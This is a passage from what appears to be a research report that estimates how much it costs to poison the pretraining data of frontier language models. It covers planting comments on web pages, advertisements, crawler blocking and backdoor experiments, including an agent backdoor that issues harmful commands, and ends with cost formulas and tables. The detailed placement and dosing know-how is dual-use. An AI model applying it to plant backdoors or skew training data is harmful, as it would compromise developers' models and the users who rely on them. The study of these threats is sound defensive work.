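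Each attempt in this calculation means trying one page, and 96.6% of pages show no sign of comments. The attacker would need to place far fewer comments than attempts, about 6,300, because 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) excludes pages with nowhere to post. This affects the price because finding that a page has no comment section costs much less than getting a comment published.

The number of attempts also depends on several things that Graf and colleagues could not measure or did not include. The table shows this number recalculated with one assumption changed at a time.

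| Assumption | Chance of inclusion per page tried | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|
| The product of the three measured chances | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| The figure in the introduction by Graf and colleagues | 0.15% | about 170,000 |
| Only pages that accept comments without an account | 0.03% | about 850,000 |
| One comment in ten is published and stays up until the crawler arrives (hypothetical) | 0.013% | about 1.9 million |
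| Enough comments to match the 250 documents in tokens | 0.13% | about 6.5 million |

In the same crawl, 84,429 of the 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had a form that visitors could use without registering. An attacker can register on many of the others, but that takes time and may require an email address or a phone number for each account.

The hypothetical rate of one in ten represents the unmeasured effect of moderation. Graf and colleagues posted no comments on real websites, because doing so could have harmed the sites and their readers. They posted only on their own private copies of a common blogging platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. Those tests confirmed that a posted comment appears in the extracted text, but they couldn't measure how many comments a real site's spam filter would block or a moderator would delete before a crawler came by. The 71.9%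 and 5.5% rates apply only to comments that are on the page when the crawler copies it. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have protections that aren't visible in a stored page.

Length may matter most. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, 250 short comments might be enough, but if it depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the corpus. Longer comments would reduce that number, but a comment of 1,680 tokens is more than 1,200 words, and moderators and filters might treat it differently from a short one.

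If all three less favourable assumptions held, the attacker would have to try about 285 million pages, equal to about 9% of the 3.15 billion pages in a single Common Crawl archive from 2022. The web has enough pages for this, but an operation on that scale would be hard to hide and no longer cheap. The published estimate of 190,000 is therefore best read as a figure for favourable conditions.

Some of the errors could help the attacker instead. Dolma 3's test for English removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, and a developer training a multilingual model would keep many of those. Frontier developers also use filters that outsiders can't run, so Graf and colleagues had to use one open pipeline as a proxy for all the secret ones, which could be stricter or more lenient.

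Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. The comparison shows how much of the web strangers can add text to, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. A long page with one planted comment also counts as a poisoned document, just as an edited article does in the Wikipedia estimate.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

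An attacker can put text on thousands of websites by buying advertising space, without asking any of the owners. However, Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills by running a program on the page. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs.

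They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a crawler that does run them. Most slots filled, but about three quarters of the advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose contents don't become part of the page's own text. A few slots contained ordinary text, but it was either topic suggestions from the advertising network or stray computer code, and none of it came from an advertiser. The inclusion probability was effectively zero, so no advertising budget would have bought a place in the corpus this way. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner selects or approves, which might end up in the corpus but are harder to place in large numbers.

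A developer may also use a language model to rewrite untidy web pages as clean prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects several kinds of poison. They planted each kind in at least 250 pages that had already passed the filters, then had a small OpenAI model paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia.

After a model paraphrased the pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them. Planted claims that one product or company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because the model restated them as ordinary content. In a test of text meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the unsafe content survived in 70% of the pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Paraphrasing is therefore a serious obstacle to a backdoor that depends on an unusual string of characters.

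These results weaken the case for combining the 0.13% inclusion probability with the 250-document figure. The 250-document backdoor made a model produce gibberish, while the inclusion probability comes from readable questions and answers. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker planting gibberish would need to try about 16 million pages to get 250 intact copies into the corpus. An attacker planting a claim would need to try about 290,000, but the 250-document experiment did not test whether 250 copies of a claim would change a model's opinion.

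### Laboratories' own crawlers and licensed text

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each run a crawler that collects web pages for training, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). Google lets website owners choose whether it may train its Gemini models on their content.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that requests from OpenAI's crawler grew by 147% and requests from Meta's by 843% between July 2024 and July 2025. The true inclusion probability could therefore be higher than an estimate from one Common Crawl archive, because a crawler that visits the same pages more often is more likely to visit while a planted comment is still up, and one that visits new pages gives the attacker more places to post.

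More websites are blocking AI crawlers. Most do so in robots.txt, a file where owners state which crawlers may visit. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti that 10.6% of the top million websites fully block OpenAI's crawler. If pages with comments were blocked at the same rate, and the crawler obeyed every block, the 0.13% would drop only to about 0.12%.

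Robots.txt is a request, and crawlers don't always comply. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues, who found that crawlers obey stricter instructions less often. A block by a network company is harder to ignore because the company can refuse the connection. *Towards an Agent-First Web* reports that Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. This could stop an attacker from using many pages, but no published estimate shows how many of those pages have comment sections.

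The blocks may matter more for the honest text they remove. *Who sets the consent signal?* also cites a 2026 finding that, among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable ones disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to three training corpora, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that, in the year to April 2024, such restrictions went from covering almost none of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains to covering more than a quarter.

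An attacker will always allow crawlers on their own pages. If reputable sites block them, planted claims will have fewer honest pages to compete with, though each claim is no more likely to reach the corpus. This would help an attacker who wants to shift what a model says on a topic, but it would do little for one planting a backdoor, since almost no other pages contain a rare trigger anyway.

Developers can recover some of the missing text by buying it from publishers. A stranger can't easily add an article to a newspaper's archive, so each licensed document is probably harder to poison than a web page. But a publisher might include readers' comments in the material it sells, and a stranger could place text in those. OpenAI's public summary doesn't show whether its partners' data includes comments or what share of the corpus that data makes up.

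## How much poison a model needs: controlled training experiments

If each web page has a 0.13% chance of entering a training corpus, an attacker who needs 250 documents in it has to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who needs 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus must place more than 20,000 times as much text. Researchers have to train models on poisoned data to find out which requirement is closer to the truth. These runs are expensive, so the models are far smaller than the ones companies sell.

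### The older assumption of a fixed share

Zhang and colleagues followed the older practice of setting the amount of poison as a share of the training data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison.

Researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models. Three were backdoors that made the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its prompt, or answer harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model favour one product over a rival or get a factual comparison wrong.

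They then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish backdoor in tenfold steps, down to 0.0001%. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and they describe it as clearly effective from 0.001% upwards. Poisoning 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which is a hundredth of what a 0.1% share requires.

However, this experiment could not distinguish the effect of the poisoned share from the effect of the number of poisoned tokens, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens. In a corpus of that size, 0.001% is one million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. The results would look the same if an attacker needed a fixed amount of text between those two figures.

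### The same 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

Souly and colleagues separated the two explanations by varying the size of the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and corpus with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, running each setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

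The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is low for text a language model can predict well and very high for random characters. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents were 0.007% of the smallest corpus and 0.00016% of the largest, so the poisoning rate varied by a factor of 43 with little effect on the outcome. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

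The two studies agree on the amount of poisoned text needed. At 1,680 tokens each, 100 documents contain 168,000 tokens and 250 contain 420,000. Both totals fall between 100,000 and one million tokens, the bounds on the earlier result.

Because Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts, the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could differ between model sizes. The steepest rise consistent with their results would be from just over 100 documents in the 6-billion-token corpus to 250 in the 260-billion-token one. If the requirement kept growing as the same power of corpus size, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take about 600 documents, a ten-thousandth of the six million that a 0.1% share would require. The exact count therefore matters much less to an attacker's costs than whether the pattern holds at that scale.

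The researchers repeated the test with a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also trained versions from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's original training on batches containing only poisoned samples. Each version learned the backdoor after four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

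Four of Pythia's batches hold about 4,100 samples, far more than 250. Packing many poisoned samples into each batch may explain part of the difference, because the models needed more of them when they made up a higher proportion of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text, which would mean that samples sharing an update are partly wasted. Documents scattered through a web corpus would rarely share a batch, so a real attacker would probably avoid this waste. The number of poisoned samples needed may therefore stay nearly constant as the corpus grows but still differ between behaviours.

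### Why clean text may not dilute the poison

The evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison is mixed. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they train on. They cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, who concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. But Zhang and colleagues mention other work that found no clear relationship, and in their own experiments only the backdoor that repeated private text seemed to work better in larger models.

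Greater efficiency in large models can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were just as vulnerable when trained on four times as much clean text with no change in size. A simpler reason may be that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model almost no examples that conflict with the poisoned ones.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even strengthen the poison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on requests to name a bird. In the poisoned examples, the user had a particular first name and the answer was an obsolete bird name from the 1830s. In the clean examples, the user had a different name and the answer was a current bird name. They then asked the model general questions and recorded how often it answered as if it were living in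 the 19th century.

After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, the model did this in 8.1% of its answers to users with the chosen name. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the figure to 71.9%, while users with other names rarely got such answers. The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the name with a question about birds, so the model can't tell which of the two calls for old-fashioned language. The clean examples ask about birds without the name, which leaves the name as the only feature that can explain the difference.

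In these experiments, the result depended on both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 5,000 examples, the effect was strongest at intermediate poisoning rates and almost disappeared when the data was all clean or all poisoned. The number also mattered in Gemma, a smaller open model, where 600 poisoned examples among 20,600 produced the old-fashioned persona in 77.3% of answers, while 100 in a training set of the same size produced it in 7.7%.

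Almost all the text in a pretraining corpus lacks the trigger, so the corpus might provide this contrast at no cost to the attacker. But the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data did not produce it. The experiments also used fine-tuning, so they don't show whether ordinary web text would strengthen a backdoor planted during pretraining.

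### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch languages when a trigger appeared. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

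They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests after a trigger. They fitted an equation to those results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this equation, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations fit the same points, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

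*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar quantity. In its experiments, models of up to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on settings that the attacker doesn't control. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far the model's parameters move at each update. Poisoning fine-tuning takes fewer examples than poisoning pretraining, but outsiders have much less access to fine-tuning data.

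### Where the share still matters

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

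Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the runs. If the attacker adds a fixed number of documents, ε shrinks as the corpus grows, so a corpus ten times larger divides the damage by 10^a (10 if a is 1, 100 if a is 2).

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the training objective varies smoothly with the amount of poison. A little poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near its minimum, the loss on clean text grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with ε².

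The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples in language data that carry a lot of information. In a simplified model of such data, the exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful relative to parameters. A higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. If q is 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so a tenfold larger corpus would cut the damage by a factor of about 4 or 21, respectively. In both cases, an attacker who wants to lower a model's general quality would have to place more poison as corpora grow. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the text, too little to have a noticeable effect on general quality.

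Shifting a model's opinion looks more like planting a backdoor, at least before post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and mixed short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor into the training data. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

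At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the score rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 points in the largest. The larger models had larger corpora, so the same rate meant more poisoned text, which explains much of the pattern. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both received somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Other pairs match less well. The score rose by 16.0 points in the 150-million-parameter model with 600,000 poisoned tokens, but by 11.2 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 520,000.

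### Whether planted behaviour survives post-training

When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had arranged the poison. In fine-tuning runs where all the poison came first, enough clean data afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

They ran a small simulation of post-training but did not test a realistic version. They took models that had the language-switching backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would include such examples only by luck, or if ordinary safety training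 happened to cover the same behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues used a more realistic procedure. They fine-tuned their poisoned models on helpful and safe answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three of the four behaviours left a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts and also persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

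The backdoor for harmful requests did not work. Before safety training began, the models had not learned to answer a harmful request coherently after the trigger, so safety training did not cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour takes more poison than the others, or a more capable model. Producing gibberish is easier because the model only has to stop writing sensibly.

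The changes of opinion were less durable in the models that Graf and colleagues trained. Fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples reduced the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 11.2 points to 2.3. Raising the poisoning rate a hundredfold, to 0.1%, increased the shift before fine-tuning to 19.0 points, but the shift after it was still only 2.6, so an attacker who paid for the extra text would have gained almost nothing in the finished model.

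Larger models also kept less of the shift. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a conversation, as in many ordinary web comments, the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model disappeared. These are averages over only three pairs of companies, so the small differences after fine-tuning may be partly noise.

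Zhang and colleagues found a lasting change in their models' opinions, including in the 7-billion-parameter model, but they formatted the poison as conversations and tested only a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Whether the effect lasts therefore depends on the behaviour, the form of the text and the post-training that follows, as well as the number of poisoned documents.

### A harder behaviour with full post-training

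Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could be used to control an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command whenever the trigger appeared.

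When the trigger could occur in an ordinary request, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in 50.9% of single attempts, which is the rate a single user would face. Over 32 attempts per test prompt, it issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts, a figure more relevant to an attacker who needs just one success among many users. When the trigger was a rare string, the two rates were only 1.8% and 10.5%.

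The ordinary trigger worked more often in larger models, succeeding on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Changes of opinion showed the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping less of them. But results varied widely between runs with the same settings, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs at 1.7 billion parameters. The wording of the poison also mattered. The same amount in a different style worked on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model.

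This backdoor persisted through post-training and became more effective. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, probably because the model had learned the format of the test conversations. DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed the success rate.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, by contrast, clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The content of the DPO examples may explain the difference. That backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, the same behaviour the DPO examples discouraged. The DPO examples for the agents were also about safe conversation, which has little to do with computer commands. If this explanation is right, ordinary safety training protects better against backdoors that break familiar safety rules than against ones that cause behaviour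 nobody thought to train against.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. The table shows the results for the rare-string trigger after all post-training, with one run per row.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
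| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely. It also failed with the ordinary trigger at all three sizes. This is strong evidence against applying the 250 figure to every kind of attack, but it doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiment. The documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the poison in the gibberish experiment. The runs with 2,500 documents are closer to that experiment in total text, and none of them exceeded 1.4%.

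With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was 20.8% on the middle-sized model and below 1% on the other two. These results don't fit a rule based only on the number of poisoned documents, which predicts similar rates for all three models, or one based only on their share of the training data, which predicts the highest rate for the smallest model. Chance could explain much of the difference, since three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the 0.1% poisoning rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Repeated runs at each dose would show whether the number of documents needed to teach complex behaviours stays constant across model sizes. Until then, an estimate of what such an attack costs should allow for at least tens of thousands of documents.

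### The distance to a frontier model

Training a model takes six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, so by this rule its training took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use about 25,000 times as much. The gap in data is smaller. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is about 38 times the size of the experiment's largest corpus, which was 43 times the size of its smallest.

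The compute gap is wider for experiments that test whether poison persists through post-training. The largest model that Zhang and colleagues both poisoned in pretraining and post-trained took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/120,000 of the compute for the same frontier run. They trained on only about 5% of the original developers' corpus. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack's success kept rising with model size up to 4 billion parameters. But three model sizes are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, and frontier developers may use far more post-training data. Many also add a midtraining stage, whose effect on poison Hu and colleagues describe as unknown.

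Zhang and colleagues propose that frontier developers measure how much poison a model needs by planting harmless backdoors in their large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking which ones remain in the finished model. Since the developers would be paying for these runs anyway, the test would add little to the cost.

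## The price of a whole attack: published estimates and a worked calculation

Most published cost estimates for poisoning a language model cover only writing the poisoned text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported one of the lowest, $5 for enough false medical articles to make a small model's answers more harmful. An attacker also has to get the text into a developer's corpus, and may want to test the attack on their own model first. Either step can cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as the writing.

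### Five dollars of medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues classed as vulnerable any part of The Pile, an open collection of training text, that people could add to without peer review, expert checks or something equally strict. Common Crawl and the question-and-answer site StackExchange fell into this group, but collections of medical research papers did not. They counted Wikipedia as stable because of its volunteer moderators, though they acknowledged that a well-timed edit could still get through. AMPLYFI's company blog post *Data poisoning the silent threat to medical market intelligence and LLMs* reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from the vulnerable parts.

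Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write false articles on general medicine, medications and neurosurgery. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. According to the researchers, 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens each cost less than $100, or at most about $3.30 per million tokens.

They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model was trained only on clean text, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the data for the other six. At 0.5%, the training data included about 157 million poisoned tokens, but 50,000 articles contain only 30 million. If 50,000 articles were used for each model, the average article appeared about five times in its data, or ten times at the 1% rate. On the web, an attacker would have to place every copy separately and hope that the developer's deduplication missed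 them, or pay for several times as many articles.

The $5 figure comes from a test with much less poisoned text, all of it about vaccines. Futurism quotes the paper as saying that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The replacement tokens came from 2,000 articles. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful at that rate and over 10% at ten times that rate.

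The 4.8% could be an increase in percentage points or a relative increase. If it is in percentage points, a clean model gave harmful answers somewhat over 2% of the time and the poison roughly tripled that rate. If it is relative, the clean rate was just under 7% and the poison raised it by only a third of a point. The first reading seems more likely, because the researchers judged harm by reading hundreds of passages and could hardly have detected such a small change.

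This attack needed no trigger, so anyone who asked a poisoned model about vaccines might get a harmful answer. Alber and colleagues found that poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, including questions from medical licensing exams. AMPLYFI reports that supervised fine-tuning was not enough to prevent the misinformation. Graf and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning removed most of the planted preference in their larger models, so the evidence on how long false claims last is mixed.

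All these results come from a simulation in which the training program mixed the false articles directly into the data, so nobody had to publish them or get them past a filter. The $5 therefore paid for text that was certain to reach the model.

### Keeping the same share of a larger corpus

Alber and colleagues also estimated the price of poisoning Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. According to Kowatek, they estimated that it would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. AMPLYFI reports a general ceiling of $1,000 from the same study. Poisoning 0.001% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take 150 million tokens, or 300,000 articles of 500 tokens each. At $5 for every 2,000 articles, this would cost $750, which is still below that ceiling.

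These larger estimates assume that the poison has to keep the same share of the corpus as the corpus grows. The vaccine result can't confirm this, because it comes from only one corpus size. If the number of poisoned documents matters instead of their share, as in the 250-document experiment, the original 2,000 articles might be enough for a corpus of any size.

The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, and 150 million is about 360 times as many. At an assumed round price of $10 per million output tokens (list prices vary widely), generating the smaller amount costs $4.20 and the larger $1,500. An attacker who could afford one could probably afford the other, so it hardly matters which assumption is right if we consider only the cost of generating the text.

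It matters a lot for placement. The table shows the cost of placing the same amounts of poison, using the 0.13% inclusion probability for web comments and an assumed cost of one cent per page the attacker tries.

| Poison required | Documents | Cost of text at $10 per million tokens | Pages to try | Cost of placement at 1 cent a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 tokens, for a corpus of any size | 250 | $4.20 | 190,000 | $1,900 |
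| 1 million tokens, for a corpus of any size | 2,000 | $10 | 1.5 million | $15,000 |
| 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens | 40,000 | $200 | 30 million | $300,000 |
| 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens | 300,000 | $1,500 | 220 million | $2.2 million |

An attack at a fixed share of 15 trillion tokens would therefore cost millions of dollars, rather than the $750 for its text alone. The cost could be even higher, because the 0.13% inclusion probability comes from comments of about 50 tokens, and a website is less likely to accept a 500-token article as a comment. An attacker could publish the articles on their own pages instead, but that probability doesn't apply to those pages.

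### A backdoor for less than $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the software security company Semgrep, demonstrated a more dangerous behaviour at a similarly low price. She fine-tuned an open model until it reliably wrote code with a serious security flaw. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. In an earlier, harmless test, fine-tuning made a model switch coding conventions even when instructed not to. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

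This price isn't comparable with the cost of poisoning a frontier model. Paxton-Fear chose the training data and ran the training herself, so her examples were certain to be included. No developer filtered them or trained the model further afterwards. The ten examples were also mixed with far less other data in a short fine-tuning run than they would be in trillions of tokens of web text.

An attacker using this method would poison a model rather than another developer's data, and would then have to persuade people to use that model. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosts more than a million of them, so a new upload may attract few users. The $100 does not cover the work of getting people to trust a new model.

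*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model attacked through cheap fine-tuning is unlikely ever to go into production. That seems right for a frontier developer, which has no reason to build its product on a stranger's model. It is less convincing for a small company that downloads an open model because, as Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns, users currently have no reliable test for such tampering.

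### Adding preparation and placement

A fuller estimate of the cost of poisoning a frontier model needs three parts: the preparation, the number of documents, and the price of getting each one into the corpus. They combine as follows:

C = F + n × c ÷ p

C is the total cost of the attack, F is the cost of preparing it, n is the poison count, c is the cost of one attempt to place a document, and p is the inclusion probability. Dividing c by p gives the average cost of each document that reaches the corpus, including failed attempts.

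The attack pays on average if

q × V > C

where q is the chance that the model learns the behaviour and still has it at release, and V is what the behaviour would then be worth to the attacker. The four chances of success from the start of the report are all still here. The chance of getting into the corpus has moved to the cost side, because the attacker keeps trying until enough documents are in. Learning and persistence make up q. The chance that somebody later supplies the trigger or asks about the topic is part of V.

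For F, suppose the attacker rehearses once by training a copy of the 13-billion-parameter model from the 250-document experiment, which takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. At 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, Epoch AI's conversion from FLOP to dollars gives about 23,000 GPU-hours and a cost of about $46,000. The cost varies from $24,000 to $114,000 over the full ranges of utilisation and price that Denain and Wu used for pretraining.

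Training even a small model to test the false text costs far more than the text itself. By the same calculation, training a model with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, as Alber and colleagues did, costs about $5,600, while the false articles for a corpus of that size cost $5.

An attacker may need more than one rehearsal. Hu and colleagues got widely varying results when they repeated an attack with the same settings, so a single test could easily be misleading. Three rehearsals with a 13-billion-parameter model would cost about $137,000.

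However, an attacker can learn a lot from other people's experiments. Training the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch would cost about $570,000 at the same utilisation and price, but anyone can read the results for free. An attacker can also resume training from a published intermediate version of an open model, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. F could therefore be close to zero for an attacker willing to rely on published results.

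The cost of an attempt, c, is the least certain cost input because nobody has published a measurement of it. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents. They judge that automated commenting could do this, but don't estimate what it would cost. This calculation assumes between $0.001 and $0.10 per page.

Those amounts look small because the attacker would place comments on only about 6,300 of the 190,000 pages. If nearly all the money goes on those comments, the attacker would spend between 3 cents and $3 on each. Three cents leaves almost nothing for creating accounts or replacing those that moderators ban. At $10 per million tokens, generating a new 1,680-token document for each comment would alone use more than half of it. Three dollars could pay for several minutes of cheap human labour.

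With 250 documents and an inclusion probability of 0.13%, placement costs $190 at the lowest cost per page, $1,900 at one cent per page and $19,000 at the highest. Adding one rehearsal brings the total to about $46,200, $47,900 or $65,000. A hundredfold increase in the cost per page raises the total by only about 40%, because the rehearsal accounts for most of it.

### How the ratio changes

The table compares these costs with the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. Each row except the last adds an expense to the attacker's total, and placement is priced at one cent per page.

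| What the attacker pays for | Attacker's cost | Ratio of $500 million to that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 250 documents | $4.20 | About 120 million to 1 |
| Text and placement | About $1,900 | About 260,000 to 1 |
| Text, placement and one rehearsal | About $48,000 | About 10,000 to 1 |
| The same items with unfavourable assumptions about placement | About $2.9 million | About 170 to 1 |

The ratio in the top row has almost no meaning because it depends on the price of writing text, which is not the difficult part of an attack. Souly and colleagues made their gibberish by drawing tokens at random, which costs practically nothing, so the ratio could be arbitrarily high.

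The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is more informative, but it assumes the attacker pays for a rehearsal, which is optional. Without one, the ratio goes back to 260,000 to 1, and the attacker has less idea of whether the attack will work.

The bottom row combines the earlier unfavourable assumptions about registration, moderation and comment length, which raise the number of pages the attacker must try to about 285 million. At ten cents per page, this would cost $28.5 million, and the ratio of the developer's spending to the attacker's would fall below 20 to 1. The developer still spends more than the attacker under every assumption here, but the ratio varies by a factor of several million.

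### What success would have to be worth

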